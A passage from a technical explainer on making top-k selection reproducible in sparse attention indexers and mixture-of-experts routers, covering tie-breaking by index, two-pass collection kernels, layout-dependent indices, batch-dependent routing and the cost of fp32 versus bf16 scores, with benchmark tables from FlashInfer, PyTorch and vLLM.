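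Modular also puts the tie-break into the key that its kernel compares, so the selected set follows the rule without a separate step. Sorting the output adds more work. Modular reports that for short rows, ranking the selected candidates is most of the kernel's work, and callers who don't need an ordered list can skip it. The stable release selects deterministically by default but the version described in the previous section does not, so switching between them without setting the option changes whether determinism is guaranteed.

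An fp32 score takes 32 bits of a 64-bit key, leaving 32 bits for the index. PyTorch's newer kernel for k = 16 or 32 packs its keys this way.

### What a shorter key would sacrifice

A 32-bit key would halve the memory. For bf16 scores it can be lossless, because 16 bits remain for the index, enough for 65,536 candidates. An fp32 score fills all 32 bits, so the index has to overwrite the score's lowest bits.

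| Candidates | Bits for the index | Significant bits left for the score | Gap between values from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 16 | 0.00003 |
| 131,072 | 17 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 262,144 | 18 | 6 | 0.031 |

A router with 256 experts would still have much finer scores than bf16, while an indexer with 131,072 positions would have coarser scores than bf16. The fp32 scores 1.0020 and 1.0035 remain distinct in the first row of the table but become equal in the second, where the candidate with the smaller index would win despite its lower fp32 score.

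A kernel like this gives the same answer on every run, which removes one source of flips, but its selections would differ from those of a kernel that ranks full fp32 scores, which adds another. Users could easily take the identical results across runs as proof that the kernel works.

### Counting before writing

Two-pass collection doesn't change the scores. It starts after radix select has found the k-th highest score, which serves as the threshold, and it replaces the atomic counters that assign output positions in order of arrival. Each block of threads first counts its candidates above the threshold and those equal to it. The kernel then computes prefix sums, which are running totals of these counts over all earlier blocks. The totals determine where each block writes, so the order in which blocks finish no longer matters.

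Suppose four blocks share the eight scores from before. The threshold is 9, two candidates are above it, and two places are left for ties.

| Block | Candidates | Above 9 | Equal to 9 | Ties in earlier blocks | Ties it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 6, 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Block A writes candidate 1 to the first place. Block D has one higher-scoring candidate before it, so it writes candidate 6 to the second place. Ties start at the third place, so block A writes candidate 0 there and block B writes candidate 3 to the fourth. The two ties before block C fill the remaining places, so it leaves out candidate 5. The output is 1, 6, 0, 3 on every run.

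The threads within each block have to follow the same procedure among themselves. PyTorch's newer radix kernel does this when the user turns on deterministic algorithms. It stores both counts in the two halves of one 32-bit integer, so a single prefix sum produces both totals. PyTorch estimates that its version without the guarantee runs about 5 to 10% faster. When several blocks share a row, each block also has to wait for all the earlier ones to finish counting, because its places depend on their counts.

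### Repeatable is not the same as smaller index first

Two-pass collection follows the smaller-index rule only if the threads go through the candidates in index order, and in fast kernels they often don't. GPUs read memory most efficiently when neighbouring threads read neighbouring values, so with four threads, thread 0 takes candidates 0, 4 and 8, thread 1 takes 1, 5 and 9, and so on.

jiangyinzuo (2026), in *feat*, a code change proposed for FlashInfer in March 2026, kept this pattern in the library's deterministic mode. The kernel collects all of thread 0's ties, then all of thread 1's, and so on. If candidates 0, 3, 5, 7 and 8 are tied, four threads collect them in the order 0, 8, 5, 3, 7. With two places left, the winners are 0 and 8, whereas the smaller-index rule would choose 0 and 3.

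The choice is the same on every run, but it depends on the number of threads. With three places left, four threads select candidates 0, 8 and 5, while eight threads select 0, 8 and 3. Changing the block size to speed up the kernel could therefore change the selected set.

Another FlashInfer kernel that jiangyinzuo changed splits a row between several blocks and collects ties from the earlier blocks first. If its first block covered candidates 0 to 3, it would select 0 and 3 in the example with two places, while the other kernel selects 0 and 8. FlashInfer chooses between the two kernels partly by the number of rows, so a token could get a different selected set when the batch grows, even with deterministic mode on. An automated reviewer of jiangyinzuo's code pointed out that the two kernels also listed tied candidates in different orders.

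Deterministic mode is therefore enough for rerunning the same job on the same machine, which is all FlashInfer guarantees, but not for comparing two programs or two batch sizes.

zianglih (2026), in *feat*, a change that FlashInfer merged in April 2026, added the missing rule. Callers can ask for the smaller or the larger index to win, and a new routine collects the ties from contiguous stretches of the row. At first, choosing either rule also turned on deterministic mode, which callers now have to request separately.

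### What FlashInfer's options cost

jiangyinzuo timed the deterministic mode on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with random scores. On average over the tested sizes, it was slower than the default mode by these amounts:

| Score format | Slowdown | Speed compared with PyTorch's deterministic `topk` |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 10% | 1.77 times as fast |
| fp16 | 8% | 1.34 times as fast |
| bf16 | 7% | 1.31 times as fast |

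FlashInfer was slower than PyTorch mainly on short rows, and this was also true without deterministic mode.

These averages hide large differences between workloads. zianglih timed fp32 scores patterned on those of a DeepSeek indexer, which pass through a ReLU, with a k of 2,048. The times are in microseconds:

| Rows × candidates | Default | Deterministic | Smaller index first | Larger index first |
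|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 131,072 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 89.0 | 97.3 |
| 8 × 65,536 | 41.9 | 45.1 | 68.6 | 70.7 |
| 32 × 131,072 | 61.4 | 104.5 | 106.6 | 109.5 |
| 128 × 131,072 | 68.5 | 111.5 | 112.6 | 115.7 |

Here the smaller-index rule makes selection 64 to 85% slower than the default. Deterministic mode alone adds almost no time for one row but makes selection 70% slower for 32 rows. At 32 and 128 rows, adding the smaller-index rule to a program that already runs in deterministic mode takes only 1 or 2% more time.

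In the table's first row, the rule adds about 41 microseconds each time a single token selects from 131,072 positions. In a model with 60 layers that each do this, every generated token would take about 2.4 milliseconds longer. Even with the rule, FlashInfer was faster than PyTorch's deterministic `topk` on all four workloads. PyTorch took 101 microseconds on the single-row workload and 253 on the 128-row workload.

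zianglih's timings on random scores help to explain where the cost comes from. These tests also use fp32, and they combine the selection with a table lookup that sparse attention needs. With a k of 2,048, the times in microseconds include:

| Rows × candidates | Default | Deterministic | Smaller index first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16,384 | 20.5 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| 1 × 524,288 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 150.5 |
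| 16 × 524,288 | 94.2 | 96.3 | 154.4 |
| 64 × 131,072 | 63.7 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| 256 × 524,288 | 403.5 | 375.7 | 375.8 |

The smaller-index rule triples the selection time for one row of 524,288 candidates but makes selection 7% faster for 256 rows of that length. Tie-breaking can hardly explain both results, because each row needs about the same amount of it.

The choice of kernel is the more likely explanation. Only one of FlashInfer's kernels supported the tie-breaking rule in zianglih's change, so requesting the rule forced the library to use that kernel. It takes almost as long to process one row as 16, so it appears to give each row to a single block of threads. With one long row, most of the GPU is then idle, while the default kernel spreads the row over many blocks. With 256 rows, there is enough work for the whole GPU, and the forced kernel happens to be faster.

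If this is right, the threefold slowdown isn't inherent in the rule. Two-pass collection also works across blocks, as the example with blocks A to D shows, so a kernel could split a long row and still select the smaller index in a tie. To avoid the slowdown, FlashInfer would need to build the rule into its other kernel.

The forced kernel also has a size limit. With a k of 4,096, the rule was unsupported for rows of 16,384 candidates or more.

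These benchmarks don't fully measure how much time tie-breaking adds. The timings with a tie-breaking rule cover only fp32, although bf16 scores tie far more often. Neither set of results includes inputs designed to have many ties at the boundary, even though jiangyinzuo's benchmark program can generate them. The ReLU-patterned scores are the closest substitute, but in the tests with 131,072 candidates, their ties at zero would reach the boundary only if fewer than 1.6% of the scores were positive.

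Many ties could even narrow the speed gap between the two methods, because two-pass collection counts every candidate whether or not there are ties, while the default kernel's threads have to queue to update its tie counter. No published timings have tested this prediction yet.

Small percentage differences in zianglih's results may also be unreliable. Most of the times fall close to multiples of 2.05 microseconds, which suggests a coarse clock. For a selection that takes 8 microseconds, one tick of that clock changes the result by about 25%.

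### When the rule isn't available

SGLang lets users turn on both the deterministic mode and the tie-breaking rule when it runs sparse attention with FlashInfer's kernels. Both are off by default, so users have to find and enable them.

FlashInfer's `top_k_varlen`, which is designed for indexers whose rows have different lengths, has no tie-breaking option. Each of its five kernels is guaranteed to return a correct top k, but they may choose differently among candidates tied at the k-th score. By default, the function uses a table to pick a kernel based on the score format, k, the row width, the number of requests and whether the caller supplies a hint about likely winners. FlashInfer revises this table between releases. Upgrading the library or adding a request to the batch can therefore change which tied candidates win.

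Callers can prevent this switching by naming a kernel, but they still don't get a stated tie-breaking rule. They also can't pass in packed 64-bit keys, because the function accepts only fp32, fp16 and bf16 scores. Someone who needs ties to go to the smaller index has to use the ordinary `top_k` function or write another kernel.

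## When does breaking ties by index fail?

Breaking ties by smaller index makes selection reproducible only if every program gives a candidate the same index. Programs often number candidates by their place in a chunk, on a GPU or in memory, and these numbers change with the layout. Comparing logical indices, which come from the text or the model, fixes this. Even with logical indices, one input's result depends on the others when a selector chooses across a whole batch. When thousands of candidates tie, the rule always selects those at the start.

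### Indices that depend on the layout

Consider again the scores 9, 13, 6, 9, 2, 9, 11 and 4, with k = 4. Candidates 0, 3 and 5 tie for two places, and the smaller-index rule selects 0 and 3. Suppose a program splits the candidates into two chunks of four and numbers each chunk from 0. Candidate 3 is still number 3, but candidate 5 becomes number 1. If the program compares these local numbers when it merges the chunks, candidate 5 beats candidate 3 and the selected set changes from {0, 1, 3, 6} to {0, 1, 5, 6}. With chunks of two, candidates 3 and 5 are both number 1, so the rule can't break the tie between them.

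Jaber and Jaber avoid this by adding each chunk's starting position to its local indices before merging. In this example, the chunk starts at position 4, so local index 1 becomes candidate 5.

Splitting a text between GPUs creates the same problem. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training models with very long texts, describes a test run in which each GPU held 65,536 of 2,097,152 tokens. Each GPU selected 2,048 positions from its own share, and the program never merged the lists, so the result was not the top 2,048 of the whole text. A correct merge needs every candidate's score and global position, the ID of the GPU that holds it, and a deterministic rule. The GPU's ID is useful for fetching the selected positions but shouldn't influence ties, since it changes when the same text runs on a different number of GPUs.

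Memory addresses are even less stable. Programs that serve many users store each text in fixed-size pages scattered through GPU memory, and a page table records where each page is. Suppose a page holds four positions and the eight candidates are in physical pages 7 and 2. The tied candidates 0, 3 and 5 then occupy memory slots 28, 31 and 9, so breaking ties by lowest slot would select 5 and 0. If the same text were stored in pages 2 and 7 the next day, the same rule would select 0 and 3. FlashInfer has a kernel that selects by position in the text, then translates the selected positions into memory slots. It can also return the untranslated positions, which are the ones to log when comparing two runs.

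Search engines had this problem long before sparse attention. The search library Lucene breaks ties by an internal document number, which it assigns as documents arrive. Several threads add documents at once, so the numbers differ each time the search index is rebuilt. In *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, Lin and Yang (2018) built five indexes of each collection they tested and found that measures of search quality usually varied in the fourth decimal place. These differences are small, but they make it hard to use automated tests to distinguish a new bug from ordinary variation.

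Breaking ties by the collection's own document IDs made the results repeatable. It also slowed simple queries by 18 to 26%, and one kind of two-stage query by 90%, because the program had to look up these IDs while scoring. A GPU selector should avoid most of this slowdown because it usually reads the scores in text order, so it already has the logical indices.

### Experts that move

Programs that run large models often copy the busiest experts onto several GPUs. In vLLM, one such program, the experts in the model are logical experts, and their instances on particular GPUs are physical experts. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 logical experts per layer. Adding 32 copies gives 288 physical experts, or nine on each of 32 GPUs. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes the same practice in SGLang.

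vLLM's documentation has a small example with four logical experts and six physical ones:

| Physical expert | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expert, arrangement A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Logical expert, arrangement B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the documentation, arrangements A and B belong to two layers of one model, but a single layer can also change arrangement when vLLM rebalances the load. Suppose logical experts 1 and 2 tie for the last place. If the router breaks the tie by choosing the smaller physical number, it selects expert 1 under A and expert 2 under B. This change would be hard to track down because the arrangement depends on other users' earlier requests.

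Ranking physical experts has a worse flaw, because copies of one expert always have equal scores. With k = 2, two copies of expert 0 could take both places.

Modular's *single_group_router_eplb* avoids both problems by selecting logical experts first and then converting each to a physical copy. The choice of copy can still depend on the batch. Modular's *eplb_remap_kernel* lists all the batch's selections in one row and, in its simpler mode, chooses each copy by taking the selection's position modulo the number of copies. With eight experts per token and three copies, token 10's first selection is at position 80 and gets copy 2, while token 11's is at position 88 and gets copy 1. This doesn't change which logical experts are selected, and every copy of an expert has the same weights. But the copies may process different numbers of tokens, which can change the last bits of the output unless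 the arithmetic is batch-invariant.

### Selecting across a batch

So far, each token has selected its experts using its own scores. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes expert-choice routing, in which each expert instead selects a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens from a group. Several experts may therefore select the same token, while other tokens get no expert. The candidates here are tokens, and a token's index is its position in the batch.

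Suppose an expert has two places and one user's token scores 0.7:

| Other tokens in the batch | Result for the user's token |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | Selected |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | Rejected |
| 0.9 and 0.7, both later in the batch | Selected |
| 0.9 and 0.7, both earlier in the batch | Rejected |

The smaller-index rule determines the last two results. It is deterministic, so running the same batch again gives the same answer, but users don't control who shares their batch or in what order. A better tie-breaking rule wouldn't remove this dependence on the batch, because the second row has no tie. Batch-invariant arithmetic wouldn't remove it either, because the token's own score is 0.7 throughout. Yona and colleagues showed that tie handling in this kind of routing can leak information between users' requests.

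Most mixture-of-experts language models select experts separately for each token. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), this is because a model that generates one token at a time can't wait for future tokens or solve an assignment problem for the whole batch.

Token choice can still depend on the batch if each expert has a capacity limit. When too many tokens choose one expert, the program drops some, so the expert doesn't process them. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that tokens earlier in the sentence or batch have priority. The index can therefore override the scores, not just break ties. If tokens with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 arrive in that order at an expert with room for two, the program drops the third, even though it has the highest score.

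*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) instead serves tokens in order of their highest routing weight, which would drop the token with weight 0.6 if these are the tokens' highest weights. This is more sensible, but all the images in a batch still compete for expert capacity. *MASKerade* (2026) removes this competition in both training and inference by using "dropless" routing, which has no capacity limit, so experts process every token that chooses them.

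Some routers deliberately choose a token's experts based partly on the rest of the batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) speeds up text generation by using fewer different experts per batch. It gives each token a few experts based on that token's own scores, then adds others that the batch is already using. No tie-breaking rule can make such a router independent of the batch.

### Replacing the competition with a threshold

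BatchTopK sparse autoencoders have the same dependence during training. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest activations across a batch of n samples, so that a complex sample can use more features than a simple one. With k = 1 and two samples, the batch has two places:

| Sample A's features | Sample B's features | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
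| 5 and 3 | 4 and 1 | A's 5 and B's 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 2 and 1 | A's 5 and A's 3 |

Sample A's second feature switches on because sample B changed. For someone trying to interpret sample A, this would be badly misleading.

Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold θ at inference. They run the selection on a number of batches, find the smallest positive activation that survives in each, and take the average:

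θ = average over batches X of min{ z(i, j) : z(i, j) > 0 }

Here z(i, j) is the activation of feature j on sample i after the selection. If the smallest activations kept in three batches are 3.0, 3.4 and 2.9, θ is 3.1. Sample A then keeps its activation of 5 and loses its activation of 3, whatever sample B contains.

The threshold also removes the need for a tie-breaking rule. Each activation is compared with the threshold rather than with other activations, so two features with equal activations are either both kept or both dropped. The number of features per sample varies, as it already did with BatchTopK, which used anywhere from one to more than 80.

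Rounding can still turn a feature on or off if its activation is very close to the threshold θ, and a value exactly equal to θ needs a rule. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps only activations strictly above θ. Anyone who publishes an autoencoder also has to publish θ, because estimating it again from different batches may give different features from the same weights.

Routers can also select by a cutoff. In *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026), a token goes to an expert if its score for that expert exceeds the expert's cutoff, which is a moving average.

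Without such a threshold, the batch size itself can affect accuracy. In *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mixture-of-experts models with a BatchTopK router, which picks the highest expert scores across the batch. Accuracy peaked when the evaluation batch matched the training batch of 16 per device, and fell as the evaluation batch grew. Their main comparison used BatchTopK's best results. With OLMoE and an average of eight experts per token, BatchTopK solved 44.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, against 44.1% for ordinary per-token routing. That small advantage is hard to get in practice, because batch sizes vary with traffic.

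Wen and colleagues prefer to make the tokens of a single text compete with each other, which scored 46.1% and keeps other users' requests out of the selection. But a program that reads a finished text in one pass may select different experts from the program that wrote it, even with exact arithmetic. This is because the program compares all the text's tokens during training, while during generation it can compare a new token only with earlier ones, whose experts it can't revise.

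### When thousands of candidates tie

The earlier indexer has 2,048 places to fill, but only 2,000 positions score above zero. In a text of 100,000 positions, the smaller-index rule fills the remaining 48 places with the earliest of the 98,000 positions tied at zero. If the positive scores are spread evenly, nearly all of these 48 are within the first 50 tokens of the text.

Such ties are harmless in a top-k sparse autoencoder, but not in an indexer. *AttentionIndex* (2026) explains that the indexer and the main attention compute their queries and keys separately, and the main attention then runs on the positions the indexer selected. A position with an indexer score of zero can therefore still get substantial weight in the main attention.

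How often this happens depends on the model. *LiteTopK* (2026) found that first-layer scores in GLM-5.2 were concentrated between 25 and 35 on a million-token text, so ties at zero would be far from the boundary. Rounding to bf16 could still cause mass ties, because the format has only about 70 values between 25 and 35. A million scores in that range would average more than 14,000 per value, although fewer scores would share each value near the top, where the boundary is.

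The clearest measurements of the resulting bias come from other fields. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) examined models that predict missing facts in a database. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers had exactly the same score as the right one. The paper traces such ties to ReLUs that set most of the network's neurons to zero.

In *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rule matters when ties are this common. They scored lists of 31 shop products by how well three yes-or-no attributes matched a customer's history. Each list had one relevant product, which was stored first. When ties went to the smaller index, the relevant product was in the top ten 99.97% of the time. When ties were broken by a hash, a scrambled number computed from the customer and product IDs, it was there only 35% of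 the time. Picking ten products at random would give 32%, so the score was nearly useless, and the 99.97% was almost entirely due to the relevant product being stored first. With another score that tied in only 0.39% of lists, the choice of rule made almost no difference.

An indexer's candidates aren't arranged with the best one first, so favoring smaller indices may help or hurt. Jaber and Jaber justify the smaller-index rule as matching "the inductive bias of causal language modeling", but they don't test this. A preference for recent text seems at least as natural. Lin and Yang note that in tweet search, where ties are common, putting the newest tweets first improved results. For a trained model, the sensible choice is the rule its training program used, since the model may have adapted to it.

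The bias can also distort comparisons between selectors. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) found that breaking ties by document ID makes two rankings look more similar than they are. If two unrelated indexers scored every position zero, both would select the first 2,048 positions, and the recall between them would be 100%.

### Hashes, content and smoother scores

Breaking ties by hash removes the preference for low indices and is still repeatable. Guo and colleagues compute a 64-bit hash from a fixed seed, the user ID and the item ID, and fall back on the item ID if two hashes are equal. The hash must not include the candidate's storage position, or the result would again depend on the layout. They recommend checking that shuffling the candidates doesn't change the result. An earlier version of their program converted the hashes to fp32, which gave two different products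 the same value in one of 30,000 lists.

For an indexer, a tie-breaking hash would need to include the positions of both the query and the candidate. If it used only the candidate's position, ties would go to the same scattered positions for every query, which is another fixed bias.

Hashing also takes more work on a GPU. A kernel that collects ties in index order can stop when the places are full, whereas a hashed rule requires a second selection among all the tied candidates, 98,000 of them in the example above. The 48 positions it picks are no more relevant than the first 48. Hashing is useful when comparing selectors, because a shared preference for low indices would inflate the agreement between them. In a deployed model, breaking ties by logical index takes less work and is equally repeatable.

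A tie-break based on content, such as a hash of the token's activation vector, would not depend on batch order. But identical tokens in identical contexts would still tie, so the rule would need an index as a fallback. It would also not solve the main problem in expert-choice routing, where one user's token would still take a place from another's.

Model designers can also make ties rarer. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) replaces the indexer's ReLU with sigmoids, smooth functions with values between 0 and 1, so in exact arithmetic every score is above zero. Rounding limits the benefit, because in bf16 the sigmoid of anything above about 6.3 rounds to exactly 1. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) also warns that sigmoids can produce ties where they are nearly flat. The change requires training the model with the new scores, so it doesn't help anyone running existing weights.

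## Which parts of the score need fp32, and what does that cost?

Fp32 matters most in the running sum, where errors can put the wrong candidate ahead. Rounding finished scores does less harm because it can create ties but never reverses an order, and a tie-breaking rule resolves the ties. In a router, fp32 scores add almost no overhead. But an indexer may rank 250,000 entries for every token, and storing its scores in bf16 can make the selection twice as fast.

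### Four places to set the precision

A selector's score is mostly a dot product. Engineers can set the precision of the inputs, the products, the running sum, and the stored score that the top-k selection reads.

A router kernel that robertgshaw2-redhat (2026), in *Add TRTLLM DSV3 Router GEMM kernel*, added to vLLM shows all four:

| Place | Format in this kernel |
|---|---|
| Inputs (activations and router weights) | bf16 |
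| Products | fp32 |
| Running sum | fp32 |
| Stored score | fp32 or bf16 |

The kernel has two versions that differ only in the last step. One writes the fp32 sum unchanged, and the other rounds it to bf16 first.

The products are usually exact in fp32. Two bf16 numbers have 8 significant bits each, so their product has at most 16, and fp32 holds 24. Products of two fp16 numbers need at most 22 bits, so they are also exact, as are products of two fp8 or two fp4 numbers. The product of a bf16 number and an fp32 number can need 32 bits, in which case it must be rounded to fit in fp32.

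The running sum rounds after every addition, so its errors build up. If a program keeps adding 1 to a bf16 sum, the sum stops growing at 256, because the next bf16 value is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256. An fp32 sum of ones stops growing only at 16,777,216. The vLLM kernel adds 7,168 products for each score, so in bf16 it could lose many of the small ones. Hardware often avoids this by adding in fp32. Google's TPU chips, for example, multiply in bf16 and add in fp32, according to *ST-MoE* (2022), a paper on training mixture-of-experts models.

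When a sum is split between several chips, the partial totals they exchange are also part of the running sum. *ST-MoE* reports that halving the precision of these exchanges made its largest model faster but could destabilize training, so they were kept in fp32 for that model.

### Rounding a finished score can't reverse an order

Rounding to the nearest value is monotone, meaning that if a ≤ b, then round(a) ≤ round(b). To see why, suppose a rounded to a higher value than b. Then a would be at or above the midpoint between the two rounded values, and b would be at or below it. Since a ≤ b, both would have to equal the midpoint, but equal numbers round to the same value.

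This protection doesn't extend to rounding inside the sum. Suppose a selector keeps one of two candidates, and their scores are sums of three products:

Candidate 1: 1 + 0.0035 + 0.0035 = 1.0070

Candidate 2: 1 + 0.0050 + 0 = 1.0050

As in the first section's example, bf16 rounds these numbers to 1.0 below 1.0039 and to 1.0078 above it. Adding from left to right gives these results:

| Running sum | Stored score | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Result |
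|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 1.0070 | 1.0050 | Candidate 1 wins |
| fp32 | bf16 | 1.0078 | 1.0078 | Tie |
| bf16 | bf16 | 1.0000 | 1.0078 | Candidate 2 wins |
| bf16 | bf16, then converted to fp32 | 1.0000 | 1.0078 | Candidate 2 wins |

In bf16, candidate 1's sum rounds back to 1 after each small addition, while candidate 2's single larger addition rounds up. The resulting order is wrong, and a tie-breaking rule can't correct it because the scores aren't tied.

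Converting the scores to fp32 afterwards doesn't restore the precision they lost. The tied scores in the second row stay tied, because both become exactly 1.0078125. A log of fp32 router scores therefore doesn't show that the program calculated them in fp32. You can check by looking at the last 16 bits of each score, which are all zero in a bf16 number converted to fp32. If every score in the log ends that way, something rounded them to bf16 earlier.

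Converting the scores to fp32 can still be worthwhile before further arithmetic, because a softmax or sigmoid calculated in bf16 rounds them again and can create more ties.

Rounding the inputs can also reverse the order of two candidates. With the query (1, 1), each score is the sum of the two numbers in a candidate's key. Candidate 1's key is (1.0035, 1.0035) and candidate 2's is (1.0045, 1.0000), so candidate 1 scores higher, 2.0070 to 2.0045. With the keys rounded to bf16, candidate 1 scores 2.0000 and candidate 2 scores 2.0078. This happens even though rounding never reverses the order of two individual numbers, because the rounding errors add up differently in each sum.

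If the program adds anything to a score before ranking, the score should also stay in fp32 until the addition is done. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, balances the load between experts by adding an adjustable offset to each expert's score. Suppose two experts score 1.0035 and 1.0020, with offsets of 0.0010 and 0.0020. The first expert should rank higher, with a total of 1.0045 against 1.0040. If the router rounds the scores to bf16 before adding the offsets, both scores become 1.0, and the second expert ranks higher, with 1.0020 against 1.0010.

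Two programs with identical fp32 sums will select the same set if both round to bf16 the same way and break ties by choosing the smaller index. The selection is coarser than in fp32 but just as reproducible.

Rounding to bf16 usually hides small differences between two programs' fp32 sums, but it magnifies the differences it doesn't hide. For example, the fp32 number 1.00390625 rounds to 1.0 in bf16, while the next fp32 number up rounds to 1.0078. One program's score could then join a large group of tied candidates at the selection boundary while the other's lands just above it.

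A rough calculation suggests that this cancels the benefit. If the tie-breaking rule selects 30% of the tied group, a candidate that moves above the group changes the selected set only if the rule had rejected it (a 70% chance), and one that drops below it changes the set only if the rule had selected it (a 30% chance). These chances add up to 100%, so the group's two edges together carry the same risk as the single boundary with fp32 scores. This assumes that scores are spread evenly near the boundary, but it is a good reason not to use bf16 rounding to compensate for differences in reduction order.

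### Why routers can afford fp32

Engineers first moved routers to fp32 to keep training stable, not to make selection reproducible. Training mixture-of-experts models in bf16 was faster than in fp32, but unstable. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) solved this with "selective precision", which converts the router's input to fp32, does all the router's calculations in fp32, and converts the results back to bf16 before sending them to other chips. The rest of the model stays in bf16.

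They compared the three options on a model with 32 experts, after the same number of steps early in training. The quality measure is negative log perplexity, where values closer to zero are better:

| Precision | Quality | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 everywhere | −1.718 | 1,160 |
| bf16 everywhere | −3.780 (training diverged) | 1,390 |
| bf16 with an fp32 router | −1.716 | 1,390 |

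The fp32 router had no measurable effect on speed, while using fp32 everywhere reduced speed by 17%. Converting the activations to fp32 before the multiplication helped because the later steps no longer rounded to bf16, even though the activations arrived in bf16 and the conversion itself added no information. Converting the results back at the end couldn't change the selection, because the router had already made it.

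*ST-MoE* attributes the instability to the exponential functions in routers, which amplify rounding errors. For example, bf16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so rounding can change a router score near 100 by up to 0.25. After the softmax exponentiates the score, that error can make the expert's weight up to 28% too large relative to the others. *ST-MoE* also trains its routers with a penalty on large scores, which reduces errors in the weights. But if the penalty only shrank all the scores by the same factor, it wouldn't reduce ties, because the gaps between floating-point values would shrink too.

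Current frameworks have settings for the router's data type. NVIDIA's training library Megatron-Core has one, and *feat(archon): add moe_router_dtype config for FP32 router gate GEMM* (rchardx, 2026) added a similar one to AReaL, a reinforcement learning framework. The AReaL setting does the router's multiplication in fp32 but keeps the gradients in bf16 to save memory. The stated reason for using fp32 is numerical stability with many experts.

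In February 2025, DaizeDong (2025) proposed that vLLM, a program for serving models, calculate router scores in fp32 instead of its default of bf16, and described the overhead as negligible. The change wasn't merged, but vLLM now supports fp32 scores for several routers, including the one in its version of the Inkling model.

The kernel by robertgshaw2-redhat, merged a year after DaizeDong's proposal, shows that a router can store fp32 scores and still get faster. With one request at a time, a compressed version of DeepSeek-V3.1 took 8.5 milliseconds per token, down from 9.0, and generated about 6% more tokens per second. The improvement came from designing the kernel for batches of 1 to 16 tokens, and the benchmark didn't compare fp32 with bf16 scores.

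With 256 experts, storing the scores in fp32 instead of bf16 adds 512 bytes per token. This hardly matters, because the kernel has to read about 3.7 million bytes of router weights to calculate the scores.

Keeping the weights themselves in fp32 adds more overhead, because it doubles the amount of weight data to read. Modular's *router gate mixed gemv* describes a kernel that uses fp32 weights for MiniMax-M3 on an AMD GPU. The activations are bf16, and the kernel widens them to fp32 as it reads them. Widening is exact, so the result is identical to converting all the activations first, without the separate step. For the 128 experts and 6,144 inputs that Modular tuned the kernel for, fp32 weights take up 3.1 MB instead of 1.6 MB, which is still small and doesn't grow with the length of the text.

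However, a setting labelled "fp32" may cover only some of the four places. Modular's *Struct router gate mixed gemv* documents a router operation that multiplies in fp32 for small batches but can truncate its inputs to TF32 for larger ones. TF32 is an NVIDIA format with fp32's range but only 11 significant bits, so a bf16 activation fits without loss, but an fp32 weight loses 13 of its 24 significant bits. As a result, the same token can get different scores in a small batch and a large one.

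The format required for router scores may also depend on how the experts are compressed. vLLM's *gate linear*, which documents the code that calculates these scores, gives this as the reason a program can set the format after creating the router. Someone who compares a compressed model with the original may therefore unintentionally change the precision of the router's scores. Anyone reporting flips between two such models should record all four formats for both.

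### Why an indexer pays more

An indexer needs far more computation than a router, and the amount grows with the length of the text. The table compares a router with 384 experts and 7,168 inputs to DeepSeek-V4's indexer at its full context of a million tokens. The figures are for one token in one layer.

| | Router | Indexer |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates to rank | 384 | 250,000 |
| Multiplications in the dot products | 2.8 million | 2 billion |
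| Size of the scores in fp32 | 1.5 KB | 1 MB |
| Size of the scores in bf16 | 0.8 KB | 0.5 MB |

The program also reads the indexer's scores several times. Cheng and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA's production radix-select kernel scans the whole row about six times. At a million tokens, those scans read 6 MB per token and layer in fp32 and 3 MB in bf16, although some later scans may use faster cache memory. Because selection spends most of its time on memory traffic, halving the size of the scores can roughly halve the selection time.

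*DeepSeek-V4* reports that changing the index scores from fp32 to bf16 made the top-k selector twice as fast and preserved 99.7% recall. At that recall, an average of about 1.5 entries change per selection when k is 512, and about three when k is 1,024. The report doesn't give the text length or break recall down by layer, so it isn't clear how far recall falls in the worst cases.

If rounding the scores caused the whole loss, the replacements have nearly the same indexer scores as the entries they displaced. Rounding never reverses the order of two scores, so an entry can lose its place only to one with the same bf16 score, and two numbers that round to the same bf16 value differ by less than 1%. The main attention may still weight the replacements differently.

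DeepSeek made this change during training, so the model could adapt to bf16 scores. Running DeepSeek-V4 with fp32 scores is therefore more precise but less faithful to the model's training. For reproducibility, matching the original format is better than using the most precise one.

Jaber and Jaber tested the precision of the stored score more directly. They again compared their chunked program with the straightforward fp32 one on synthetic inputs, this time with 16,384 tokens and k = 512. Then they changed the chunked program's scores and its running list of the best candidates from fp32 to fp16. They measured speed and memory at 262,144 tokens.

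| | fp32 scores | fp16 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with perfect recall | 99.99% | 91.82% |
| Mean recall | 1.0000 | 0.9998 |
| Lowest recall in any row | 0.9980 | 0.9941 |
| Time | 4.31 s | 3.52 s |
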